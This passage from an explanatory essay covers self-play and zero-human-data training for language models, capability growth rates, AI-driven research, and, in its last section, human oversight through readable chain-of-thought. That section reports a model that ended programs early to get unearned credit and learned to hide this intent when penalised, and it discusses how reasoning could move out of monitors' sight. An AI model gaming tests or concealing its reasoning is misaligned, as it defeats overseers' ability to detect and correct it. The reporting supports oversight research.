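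The largest model, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks. Training on a fixed set of environments brought it to 53.0, whether the set was written by people or by GPT-5.5, a stronger model. This is good evidence that problems that adapt to the solver are better than a fixed set. But about four-fifths of the gain came from four benchmarks of puzzles similar to the training games. Scores on the two competition-mathematics benchmarks rose by only about one point. In a separate experiment with tool-use environments, the same model's average on three benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 61.1.

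SPADE also provides the clearest measurement of how much a proposer depends on human text. In the games experiment, the proposer read passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents for ideas. Its environments were as varied as 68 distinct ones in every 100 with the documents, but only 4 in every 100 without them. Without the documents, the proposer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The model trained without them reached a best score of 53.5, so the documents accounted for more than half of the improvement.

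### Compared with Go

No published language-model system has shown the open-ended improvement that AlphaGo Zero showed in Go. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play using a single method. The language models started out capable, gained between 2 and about 13 points on benchmark averages, and in some cases lost those gains within a few rounds.

Self-Guided Self-Play is the best evidence that a loop can keep making progress, since the solver was still proving new targets after 200 rounds. But Bailey and colleagues measured its progress on a fixed set of human problems and expected it to level off at about two-thirds solved. That limit is partly an assumption, because the type of curve they fitted always levels off. SPADE was still well ahead of its alternatives late in training, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure open-ended growth, and note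 that a proposer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express.

Larger experiments might turn out differently. Absolute Zero's gain grew from 5.7 points with a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 with a 14-billion-parameter one, and SPADE's also grew with model size. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether the models behind the 2026 proofs trained on problems they had set themselves, so better systems than the published ones may already exist.

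The published experiments point to an obstacle that more computing power may not remove. Unlike a stronger opponent in Go, a harder problem isn't always better practice, so a language model that proposes problems needs something besides difficulty to indicate which ones are worth setting. In the systems that held up best, people supplied it through target problems, example questions, documents or the guide's instructions. A convincing counterpart to AlphaGo Zero would have to keep getting better at problems people care about without these inputs.

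## Learning from no human data at all

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the "zero data" language models started from pretrained networks, so they don't show whether a language model could learn without any human text.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started two small networks from random parameters, trained them only on the output of computer programs that one of the networks had written, and then measured how well the other predicted real text, images and sound. Its predictions improved steadily with more computing power, but it was still far from being a usable language model.

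### Why made-up data can teach anything

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025), an earlier study of the same idea, uses the distinction between information and structure to explain how a model can learn to predict real data from computer-generated data. Running a computation on data can't add information to it. But a string of random characters already contains as much information as possible, and a model can learn nothing from it. Passing that string through a computation removes some of the information and adds patterns, which a model can learn.

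One program in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment shows how few symbols it can take to produce a long pattern. The six symbols +[.++] set a number to 1, then repeatedly print it and add 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, starting again after 255. The programming language has 19 symbols, including one that ends the program, so someone typing at random would produce these six symbols and the ending symbol about once in 900 million attempts (19⁷). Someone typing numbers at random, with 256 possible values for each, would produce the first 4,000 numbers of the sequence about once in 10^9,633 attempts.

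Real data also comes from processes with rules, so patterns common in the output of programs, such as repetition and nesting, should be common in real data too. Bloem trained models on random strings that had passed through random neural networks. The models predicted six simple test datasets better than chance.

### The generator and the learner

Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Cowsik and colleagues trained one network, the generator, to write better ones. The other network, the learner, is a small language model. Each round works like this:

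1. The generator writes a batch of programs. The researchers add some programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
2. A simulated computer runs each program and records its output as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programs can also read random bytes as input.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it, exactly as in ordinary pretraining.
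4. The generator receives a reward for each program and updates by reinforcement learning.

The simulated computer is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it could run any computation. Every string of symbols is a valid program, so the generator doesn't have to learn any syntax.

The difficult part was choosing the reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard for the learner to predict, but a generator could then earn the maximum reward with a short loop that reads random bytes and prints them. The learner's loss on those bytes, which measures how badly it predicts them, would stay at log₂ 256 = 8 bits per byte however long it trained.

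They instead rewarded programs that push the learner in the direction it has lately been moving:

r = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here θ_now is the learner's current parameters and θ_past is its parameters from halfway through the run so far. Training on the program's output would move the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, g, and P adjusts for the step size the training procedure uses for each parameter.

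As an invented example, take a learner with only two parameters and ignore P. Its recent movement is (3, 1).

| Program's output | Change that training on it would cause | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0.02, 0.01) | 0.07 |
| A new pattern related to recent ones | (2, 0.5) | 6.5 |
| Random bytes | (0.5, −1.4) | 0.1 |

Random bytes cause a large change, but not in a consistent direction, so they receive almost no reward. The formula ignores the sign, so a program that would push the learner directly backwards also receives a high reward. Keeping the sign gave worse results on most of the test data, though slightly better results on text.

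Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others on small models. A more obvious reward, how much the learner's loss on a sequence falls after training on it, did much worse.

### What the learner learned

By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers also drew 164 million programs at random, and none printed a sequence of any of these four types.

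The next table gives the loss of learners with 1 million parameters on unseen data. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 8.

| Test data | Random programs, no generator | Generator, rewards shuffled | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |

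The middle column shows the results when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each batch, so that a program's reward did not depend on its own output. This made every result worse, which is good evidence that the reward helps. But the shuffled version still achieved about three-quarters of the full method's improvement over random programs on text, and more than a third of it on images, so other parts of the procedure, perhaps the reuse of old programs, must account for much of the gain.

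To see how performance grows with computing power, Cowsik and colleagues took the best loss at each level of computing power, C, and fitted the curve

L = E + A·C^−b

where E is a floor that the loss approaches. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing power removed about 25% of the loss above the floor. In earlier studies that trained on text directly, the exponent was between 0.048 and 0.099, which corresponds to 10–20%. The exponents for images and audio were also somewhat higher than in earlier studies, but those for C code and formal mathematics were lower.

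These exponents describe how quickly the loss approaches its floor, but for a model that has never seen text, that floor may be far above the loss of a model that has. The highest exponent, 0.435 for DNA, is the least impressive because the DNA file uses only eight symbols. A model can cut its loss from 8 bits to 3 just by learning which symbols occur. The 1-million-parameter learner reached 2.29 bits.

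The learner could also pick up tasks from examples without further training. After enough examples, it could reverse a string almost perfectly, look up entries in a list, and keep track of items added to and removed from a stack. On addition, it first copied earlier numbers, then its predictions became uncertain. After about four examples it began to get the last four binary digits right, and after about eight it got the first four right as well. Models trained on random programs without a generator failed these tests.

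The experiment has three main limits:

- The largest model had 24.4 million parameters, about one 27,000th as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and could read only 4,096 bytes at a time.
- Random grammars, a type of data that people designed to have nested phrases, prepared a model better for text and code. Self-play did better on images, music and speech.
- The researchers used real web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The networks never trained on this data, but it did influence the result.

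The absolute results on text were also poor. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) reports that a predictor that uses only byte frequencies needs about 5 bits per byte on Wikipedia. The 1-million-parameter learner needed 5.34 bits per byte on web text, although it had to estimate byte frequencies from the text it was predicting.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich got much further with a larger model and no generator. Their model, with about 300 million parameters, trained on 150 billion bytes, with each sequence coming from a new, randomly chosen system of equations. They then had it read Wikipedia in six languages with its parameters fixed. After a million bytes, about 200,000 words in English, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. That is worse than ordinary language models, but striking for a model that had never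 trained on a word of any language. The researchers still used human data, since they chose the training equations by how well the model then predicted natural language. The model also has to read human text before it can predict it well. Its loss starts at 8 bits per byte, no better than guessing, and falls steadily as it reads.

### Universal structure and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by separating two things that a model normally learns together from human text. Universal structure consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting. Contingent facts are true of one particular world or dataset and could have been otherwise. They propose that a model's loss is

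L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information the model has had, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are positive constants. (C no longer stands for computing power.) More human text increases both D_c and D_u, but self-play increases only D_u.

Suppose the model is large enough for the second term to be negligible, E is 0.5, and the last two terms are 1.5 and 2.0, for a loss of 4.0. If γ is 0.5, a hundred times as much universal structure cuts the last term to 0.2 and the loss to 2.2. Another hundredfold increase brings the loss to 2.02. Self-play can never bring it below 2.0, because it does nothing about the missing facts. (These numbers are invented.)

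The formula is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately. It also can't be exactly right for a model with no contingent information, because dividing by zero would make the loss infinite, while a model that guesses at random has a loss of only 8 bits per byte.

One further experiment fits the hypothesis, however. Cowsik and colleagues took a network that had finished self-play and trained it on real data. It stopped improving after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random parameters, and after 421 million tokens of images, compared with 588 million. By the end, most of its advantage in loss had disappeared, as the formula predicts if real data eventually supplies the same universal structure. The comparison leaves out the computing power used for self-play.

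The distinction is easier to judge on particular things a model might need to know.

Arithmetic is universal, and the self-play learner worked out addition from a few examples. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), a network with 59.5 million parameters learned to carry out programs step by step by training on randomly generated ones. It then ran human-written programs for binary addition and multiplication without error, even when they took far more steps than any program it was trained on. Neither network could have worked out that people write addition with a plus sign, because that is a convention.

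A model can learn part of English grammar without English text. Many languages, including English, place phrases inside other phrases, and a model can learn to expect this nesting from programs or artificial grammars. But it has to learn from English speakers that English puts adjectives before nouns. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's results suggest that a model with the right expectations could learn such facts from far less text than developers use now, although they measured prediction and did not test grammar.

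The boiling point of ethanol, about 78°C at normal pressure, follows in principle from the laws of physics. But a universal computer can simulate countless other sets of laws equally well, and nothing in the programs indicates which set is ours. Even when a computation determines the answer, a learner may not find it. After a million binary digits of π, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model still predicted the next digit no better than chance. A model needs a measurement to learn the boiling point, and a thermometer could provide it without anyone writing it down.

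What a patient finds painful is contingent too, but a doctor or a model can learn it only from what patients report or how they react.

So a model that needs contingent facts doesn't necessarily need human text. Instruments could supply the facts of chemistry, though that would be expensive. But facts about what people mean, want and feel have to come from people in some form.

Go is an extreme case because everything about good play can be computed from the rules, and DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero all of them. Human games could have saved it some time, but they contained no necessary facts that it couldn't work out itself, so starting without them put it at little disadvantage. In Diplomacy, the habits of human players can't be derived from the rules, and DORA played against people without having learned those habits.

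### Simulation, the real world or human text first

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 for learning from experience. Each has founded a company to pursue the idea, but they now seem to disagree about where the experience should come from.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was Europe's largest ever seed investment (a start-up's first major funding). The investors include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a planned system that would learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitating anyone.

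The best reason to train an agent in a simulation is that it can fail millions of times without hurting anyone, and can practise much faster than events happen in the real world. It also wouldn't absorb the mistaken beliefs in human text. If the universal term in the formula is what limits current models, enough simulated experience could take an agent well beyond them.

But somebody has to build the simulation. In Silver's flat-earth world, the programmers would simulate a flat earth, and an agent could train in it forever without finding the mistake. Designers can reduce this problem by fitting the simulation to measurements, but then the contingent facts come from the measurements.

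Sutton makes a broader version of this objection. In August 2026 he called the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake", as The Next Web reported in *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …*. He said any simulation of the physical world is microscopic compared with the world, and that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". He also objected that somebody has to decide which data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. Cowsik and colleagues' generator partly addresses this last objection because it selects its own programs, but it doesn't address the first two.

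Sutton's alternative is an agent that never stops learning from the real world. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains the reasoning behind Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Javed, his former student. The argument is that the world is so much larger than any agent that everything the agent knows is an approximation, and approximations that work in one situation fail in the next. An agent therefore has to keep correcting itself, whereas developers train today's language models first and then mostly leave their parameters fixed.

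Neural networks that learn continually tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it can be solved completely. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design, in which every component learns all the time and each parameter has its own learning rate, which the system also learns.

In principle, this approach can learn any contingent fact, including facts about people. But learning in the real world is slow, and mistakes can do harm, so an agent can't learn medicine by trying treatments on patients at random. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system within five to ten years that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Neither Oak Lab nor Ineffable appears to have published any results yet.

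Most of the industry still pretrains on human data. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, defended this choice in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He sees imitation and reinforcement learning as parts of one process, with pretraining as the starting point for later learning from real results. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which made possible an economy that could move on to renewable energy.

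The best reason for this position is that people have spent centuries collecting contingent facts, and a model can learn many of them from text with a tiny fraction of the work needed to measure them again. Training on human text also lets people instruct a large model in ordinary language. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) shows that even an untrained language model can in principle carry out any computation, but only if somebody constructs a special code for its inputs and outputs.

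If the text is wrong, later experience may correct what the model learned from it. Suppose a pretrained model gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a false belief, and each experiment it runs gives a result that is twice as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. Seven experiments multiply the odds against the belief by 2⁷, or 128, so the model now rates it as probably false. A poor starting point can therefore take few experiments to correct, but a model this confident in the belief may never run them.

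The published results favour keeping pretraining for now. The models that proved the open conjectures of 2026 drew on human mathematics, and models trained without human data still predict text worse than ordinary language models. But Ineffable and Oak Lab are new, and nobody has tried self-play from random parameters at close to the scale of an ordinary language model. Cowsik and colleagues don't propose replacing human data. They suggest that self-play might also work from a pretrained model, to keep adding universal structure once new human text becomes scarce or expensive.

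## What follows for the pace of capability growth

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play within three days, and some people took this as a clue to how fast AI in general could improve. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, had been arguing about the subject for years. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom", while Hanson thought this unlikely.

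### The 2017 exchange

Yudkowsky's argument, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, was roughly this:

1. Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, expected slow progress because a capable system would need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field, and specialised components from many companies. Its basic design, or architecture, would matter less.
2. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better.
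3. A single lab achieved this with a simpler design than before, without a market of companies supplying the parts.
4. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, and no program had to improve its own design along the way.
5. So neither accumulated knowledge nor specialised components can be relied on to keep progress slow.

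He summed up his view as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He anticipated the objection that people took centuries to gather facts about the wider world. He replied that people learn such facts from one another, so a well-designed AI might absorb them quickly too.

Hanson answered that their dispute was about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools, and the hard part is managing the combination. Hanson therefore expected a broad system to be complex, and thought good evidence about this would have to come from broad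 systems. He had estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI across all fields might take centuries.

Language models are broad systems, and they support some of each man's claims. Human knowledge mattered much more than Yudkowsky's reading of Go implied. Every leading language model became general by learning from trillions of words that people wrote, and nobody has produced a comparable model without them. But the models absorbed that text in months, much as Yudkowsky had suggested an AI might. Training that rewarded answers checked to be correct then helped some models exceed human results in narrower fields.

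Hanson's claim that a broad system must be complex has held up less well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use many techniques, but mostly to draw out abilities that come from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. Hanson could reply that the complexity is still there, in billions of parameters, though no engineer had to manage it. He also gets some support from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the progress of early 2026 probably came from adding tools such as code interpreters and checking software. Either way, progress has been far faster than Hanson estimated.

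Hanson was right that one success in Go was weak evidence about general systems, since published self-play loops for language models tend to stall. No lab has pulled far ahead of the others so far, either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead. Anthropic's models sped up by about as much in late 2025 and caught up.

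### Computing power, verdicts and time

If training no longer needed human data, capability growth would depend on how much computing power developers had, how well each attempt was judged, and how long each attempt took.

All three were favourable in Go. Google had the chips, the rules determined who won, and a 200-move game took about 80 seconds at 0.4 seconds a move. Played one after another, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would have taken about 12 years, so DeepMind must have run about 1,500 at a time.

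If a system needs N trials, each trial takes time t, and m trials can run at once, the total time is at least

N · t / m

With 4.9 million trials of one hour each, that is 559 years in sequence, or about 20 days on 10,000 parallel copies.

Copies help only up to a point, because a system has to learn from some results before it can make better attempts. If training needs R rounds, and each round depends on the one before, the total time is also at least

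R · t

DeepMind generated games in batches of 25,000, so 4.9 million games make 196 batches. Each batch counts as one round in the table, which is an approximation because DeepMind trained continuously.

| Time per trial | One at a time | 10,000 at once | No limit on the number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds (a game of Go) | 12 years | 11 hours | 4 hours |
| One hour | 559 years | 20 days | 8 days |
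| Six months (a clinical study) | 2.45 million years | 245 years | 98 years |

Running more copies of the model would not speed up the clinical study. Ten thousand copies could write ten thousand treatment plans in minutes, but each plan would still need patients and six months of observation. Even if hospitals could run every study in a round at the same time, 196 rounds would take 98 years.

A medical AI would need fewer than 4.9 million studies, because a study of several hundred patients provides much more information than the result of one game, and a model that has read the medical literature starts well ahead of random guessing. But even ten rounds of studies would take five years. Researchers could save time by measuring an early sign of recovery, such as a blood test after two weeks, but that sign might not predict whether patients get better.

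Training can also be slow in fields with much quicker checks, because it takes many rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained in 10,400 steps, each using answers from a recent version of the model. If every step had needed an hour-long test, training would have taken at least 433 days, however many tests ran in parallel. Developers could use fewer, larger steps, but the model would then learn less from each result.

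### Where gains should come first

If this account is right, the biggest and earliest gains should be in fields where answers can be checked quickly and exactly. Models should improve at mathematics and programming before medicine or business strategy, even if their training text is equally good in all four.

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits. Pachocki reports "transformative capabilities" in two fields, mathematics and cybersecurity, where a proof or an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't. The general timing fits too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when leading labs turned to reinforcement learning and began building models that reason at length before answering.

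Progress has been less impressive where there is no exact check. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine models revised their own literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures of progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not. This complicates the prediction, because the test requires working code, which a program can check. Models have only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. If so, a quick check makes rapid progress possible, but developers still have to train on similar tasks.

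The quality of the check also matters within programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied code changes that AI agents wrote for real software projects. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. A model can therefore improve quickly on the tests while its usefulness to programmers grows more slowly.

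The evidence as a whole is also skewed toward checkable work, because that is what benchmarks measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces it from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the margin of error for the latter runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee notes that such tasks are well defined and self-contained, while in many jobs it isn't clear what needs doing or whether someone has done it well. Even if models were improving equally fast at everything, researchers would see the improvement first in mathematics and programming, where it is easiest to measure.

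Records of everyday work partly avoid this difficulty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He reports that the length of real task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The slower growth fits the prediction, since most of this work is also software and research, but with messier goals and less exact checks. The comparison doesn't show how fast models are improving in fields such as law or teaching.

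### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Models also eventually solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark, after which its scores stop being informative. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, a measure that doesn't have this problem. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own internal code that the models had not trained on.

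GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce OpenAI's major results in mathematics. Small differences in loss compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. Over 100 tokens, the second model gives the full text a probability about 3.3 million times as high (e¹⁵).

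The loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the figures, fits two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

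However, this compares the recent rate with an unusually slow period, 2022–2025. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, and then barely moved for years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average, and the recent rate is a little under three times that.

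OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw gives a similar explanation that leaves out automation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Earlier reporting supports the claim that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cited press reports that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If OpenAI has been catching up, the loss may fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog of research.

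Part of the pattern could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change, starting with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token could stay level even as a model improved. That might make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain a sudden fall two years later.

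### What the loss leaves out

Models improved a great deal during the plateau. In a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, lists some of Kaplan's figures. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

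| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores well below o1 and o3. So in 2024 and 2025, when the loss was hardly falling, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that needs the least human text.

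The opposite happened in 2026, when the loss fell sharply but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR researchers tentatively explain this by saying that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays level. Better pretraining may therefore have partly replaced reinforcement learning as the source of OpenAI's gains, without speeding up overall progress much.

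Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly because they were measured on different test data.

### When AI does the research

AI could also speed up progress by taking over the work of AI researchers. Pretraining research has one of the features that favour rapid gains, since a new method can be tested exactly by checking whether it lowers the loss. Pachocki thinks that models could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as they have in mathematics, although he acknowledges that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

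Those experiments take time. A small training run may finish in hours, but gw cites outside estimates that the largest take three to four months, so only three or four can run in sequence each year. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones. More copies of an AI researcher would produce more ideas to test, but testing them would draw on the same supply of computing power.

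A simple calculation shows why AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research very much. Suppose that programming takes up half of a research project, and that waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take up the other half. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8

times as fast. Even instant programming would only double its speed. (The equal split is invented, but the factor of eight matches Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI.) Deciding what to try next may be especially hard to automate. As Chen and colleagues note, Anthropic itself described choosing which problems matter as the remaining bottleneck in May 2026, when its Claude models were writing over 80% of its merged code.

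METR nevertheless found a substantial speed-up at Anthropic after the company gave it access to internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had some of the supporting findings removed before publication, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

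*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives the main rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. That method is the usual explanation for why the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. A change of method would raise the rate once, whereas a feedback loop in which AI improves AI should keep raising it. Another year of data from both companies should help distinguish these explanations.

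### Is human text the constraint now?

Epoch AI expected developers to use up the public supply of human text during a period that includes 2026. If a shortage were already holding OpenAI back, its models' loss should have been falling more slowly, but it fell faster than it had in years. OpenAI got past the long plateau, whatever its cause, without another supply of human text the size of the internet.

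Figures from Anthropic point the same way. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家. Two rules of thumb turn this into an amount of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the best balance between model size and text is about 20 tokens per parameter. With 10²⁶ operations, the balanced amount of text is

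√(20 × 10²⁶ / 6) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³

or 18 trillion tokens. Using ten times as many tokens per parameter, as Meta did for one Llama 3 model, would raise this to about 58 trillion. Both are well below the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public human text. The margin may be smaller than it looks, because developers discard a lot of low-quality text, and some types of network can train on more text for the same computing power. Companies may also have larger models that they haven't released.

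So the total supply of human text probably wasn't the main limit on either company's models in 2026. Computing power, research ideas, and the supply of good tasks and checks for reinforcement learning seem to have mattered more.

This doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic could have managed with much less human text, or that every field is equally well supplied. Neither company has disclosed how much of its training text was written by models. In late 2024, Understanding AI cited a report that Anthropic had already used Claude 3.5 Opus, an unreleased large model, to generate training data for a smaller one. OpenAI's loss figures are also for code, where model-written text is easy to check. A shortage of good writing about history or law might not affect those figures. Outsiders could find out only if a company published its loss on new human writing in such fields and the share of its training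 text that people wrote.

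## What training without human data does to human oversight

Human data teaches a model facts and skills, and it also helps people supervise the model. A model trained on human text usually writes in languages people know and uses concepts they share, so they can follow much of what it does. It also learns what people want from it through human demonstrations and ratings. If developers replace human data with self-play or rewards for answers that pass a check, the model could become harder to follow or learn less about what people want.

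Understanding a model's methods and controlling its aim are separate problems. A model could explain itself in perfect English while working towards something nobody asked for, or do exactly what its users want by methods they can't follow. Neither problem mattered for AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of Go set its aim and people could see who had won without understanding the moves.

### Reasoning that people can read

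Many language models now write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating and other misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google counts this among its most effective monitoring techniques. This monitoring works largely because pretraining includes so much text in which people explain their thinking. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the model's reasoning readable.

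DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave an early sign of this. DeepSeek rewarded it only for right answers and the required format, and its reasoning became hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

For an English question, reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn a reward of 0.9. Guo and colleagues tested this reward on a smaller model. It kept the model's language consistent throughout training, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but lowered programming scores slightly.

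The correction had little downside, but the problem was mild, since anyone who reads both languages can follow such reasoning. The reward also measures only which language the words are in, so a model could earn the full reward by writing fluent English that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

Silver and Sutton expect AI reasoning to move much further from human language. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and that a system learning from experience could discover more efficient ones, such as calculations on continuous quantities instead of words. They acknowledge that this may make AI systems harder to interpret. They cite AlphaProof as an example of unfamiliar reasoning, saying it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that people designed and can read,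 so it is weak evidence that better reasoning has to be unreadable.

Developers may have models write out less of their reasoning anyway, because writing out every step takes time and computing power. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, discusses a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique in which models reveal less of their thinking. He warns that such techniques may make monitoring difficult or impossible.

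### A penalty that hid the cheating

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by training on it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of an unreleased model working on coding tasks. The unreleased model sometimes ended a program early to get credit without doing the work, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. Windows Central's *OpenAI study says punishing AI models for lying doesn't help* reports that penalising such thoughts improved performance in the short term, but some of the cheating continued, and the model could learn to hide its intentions.

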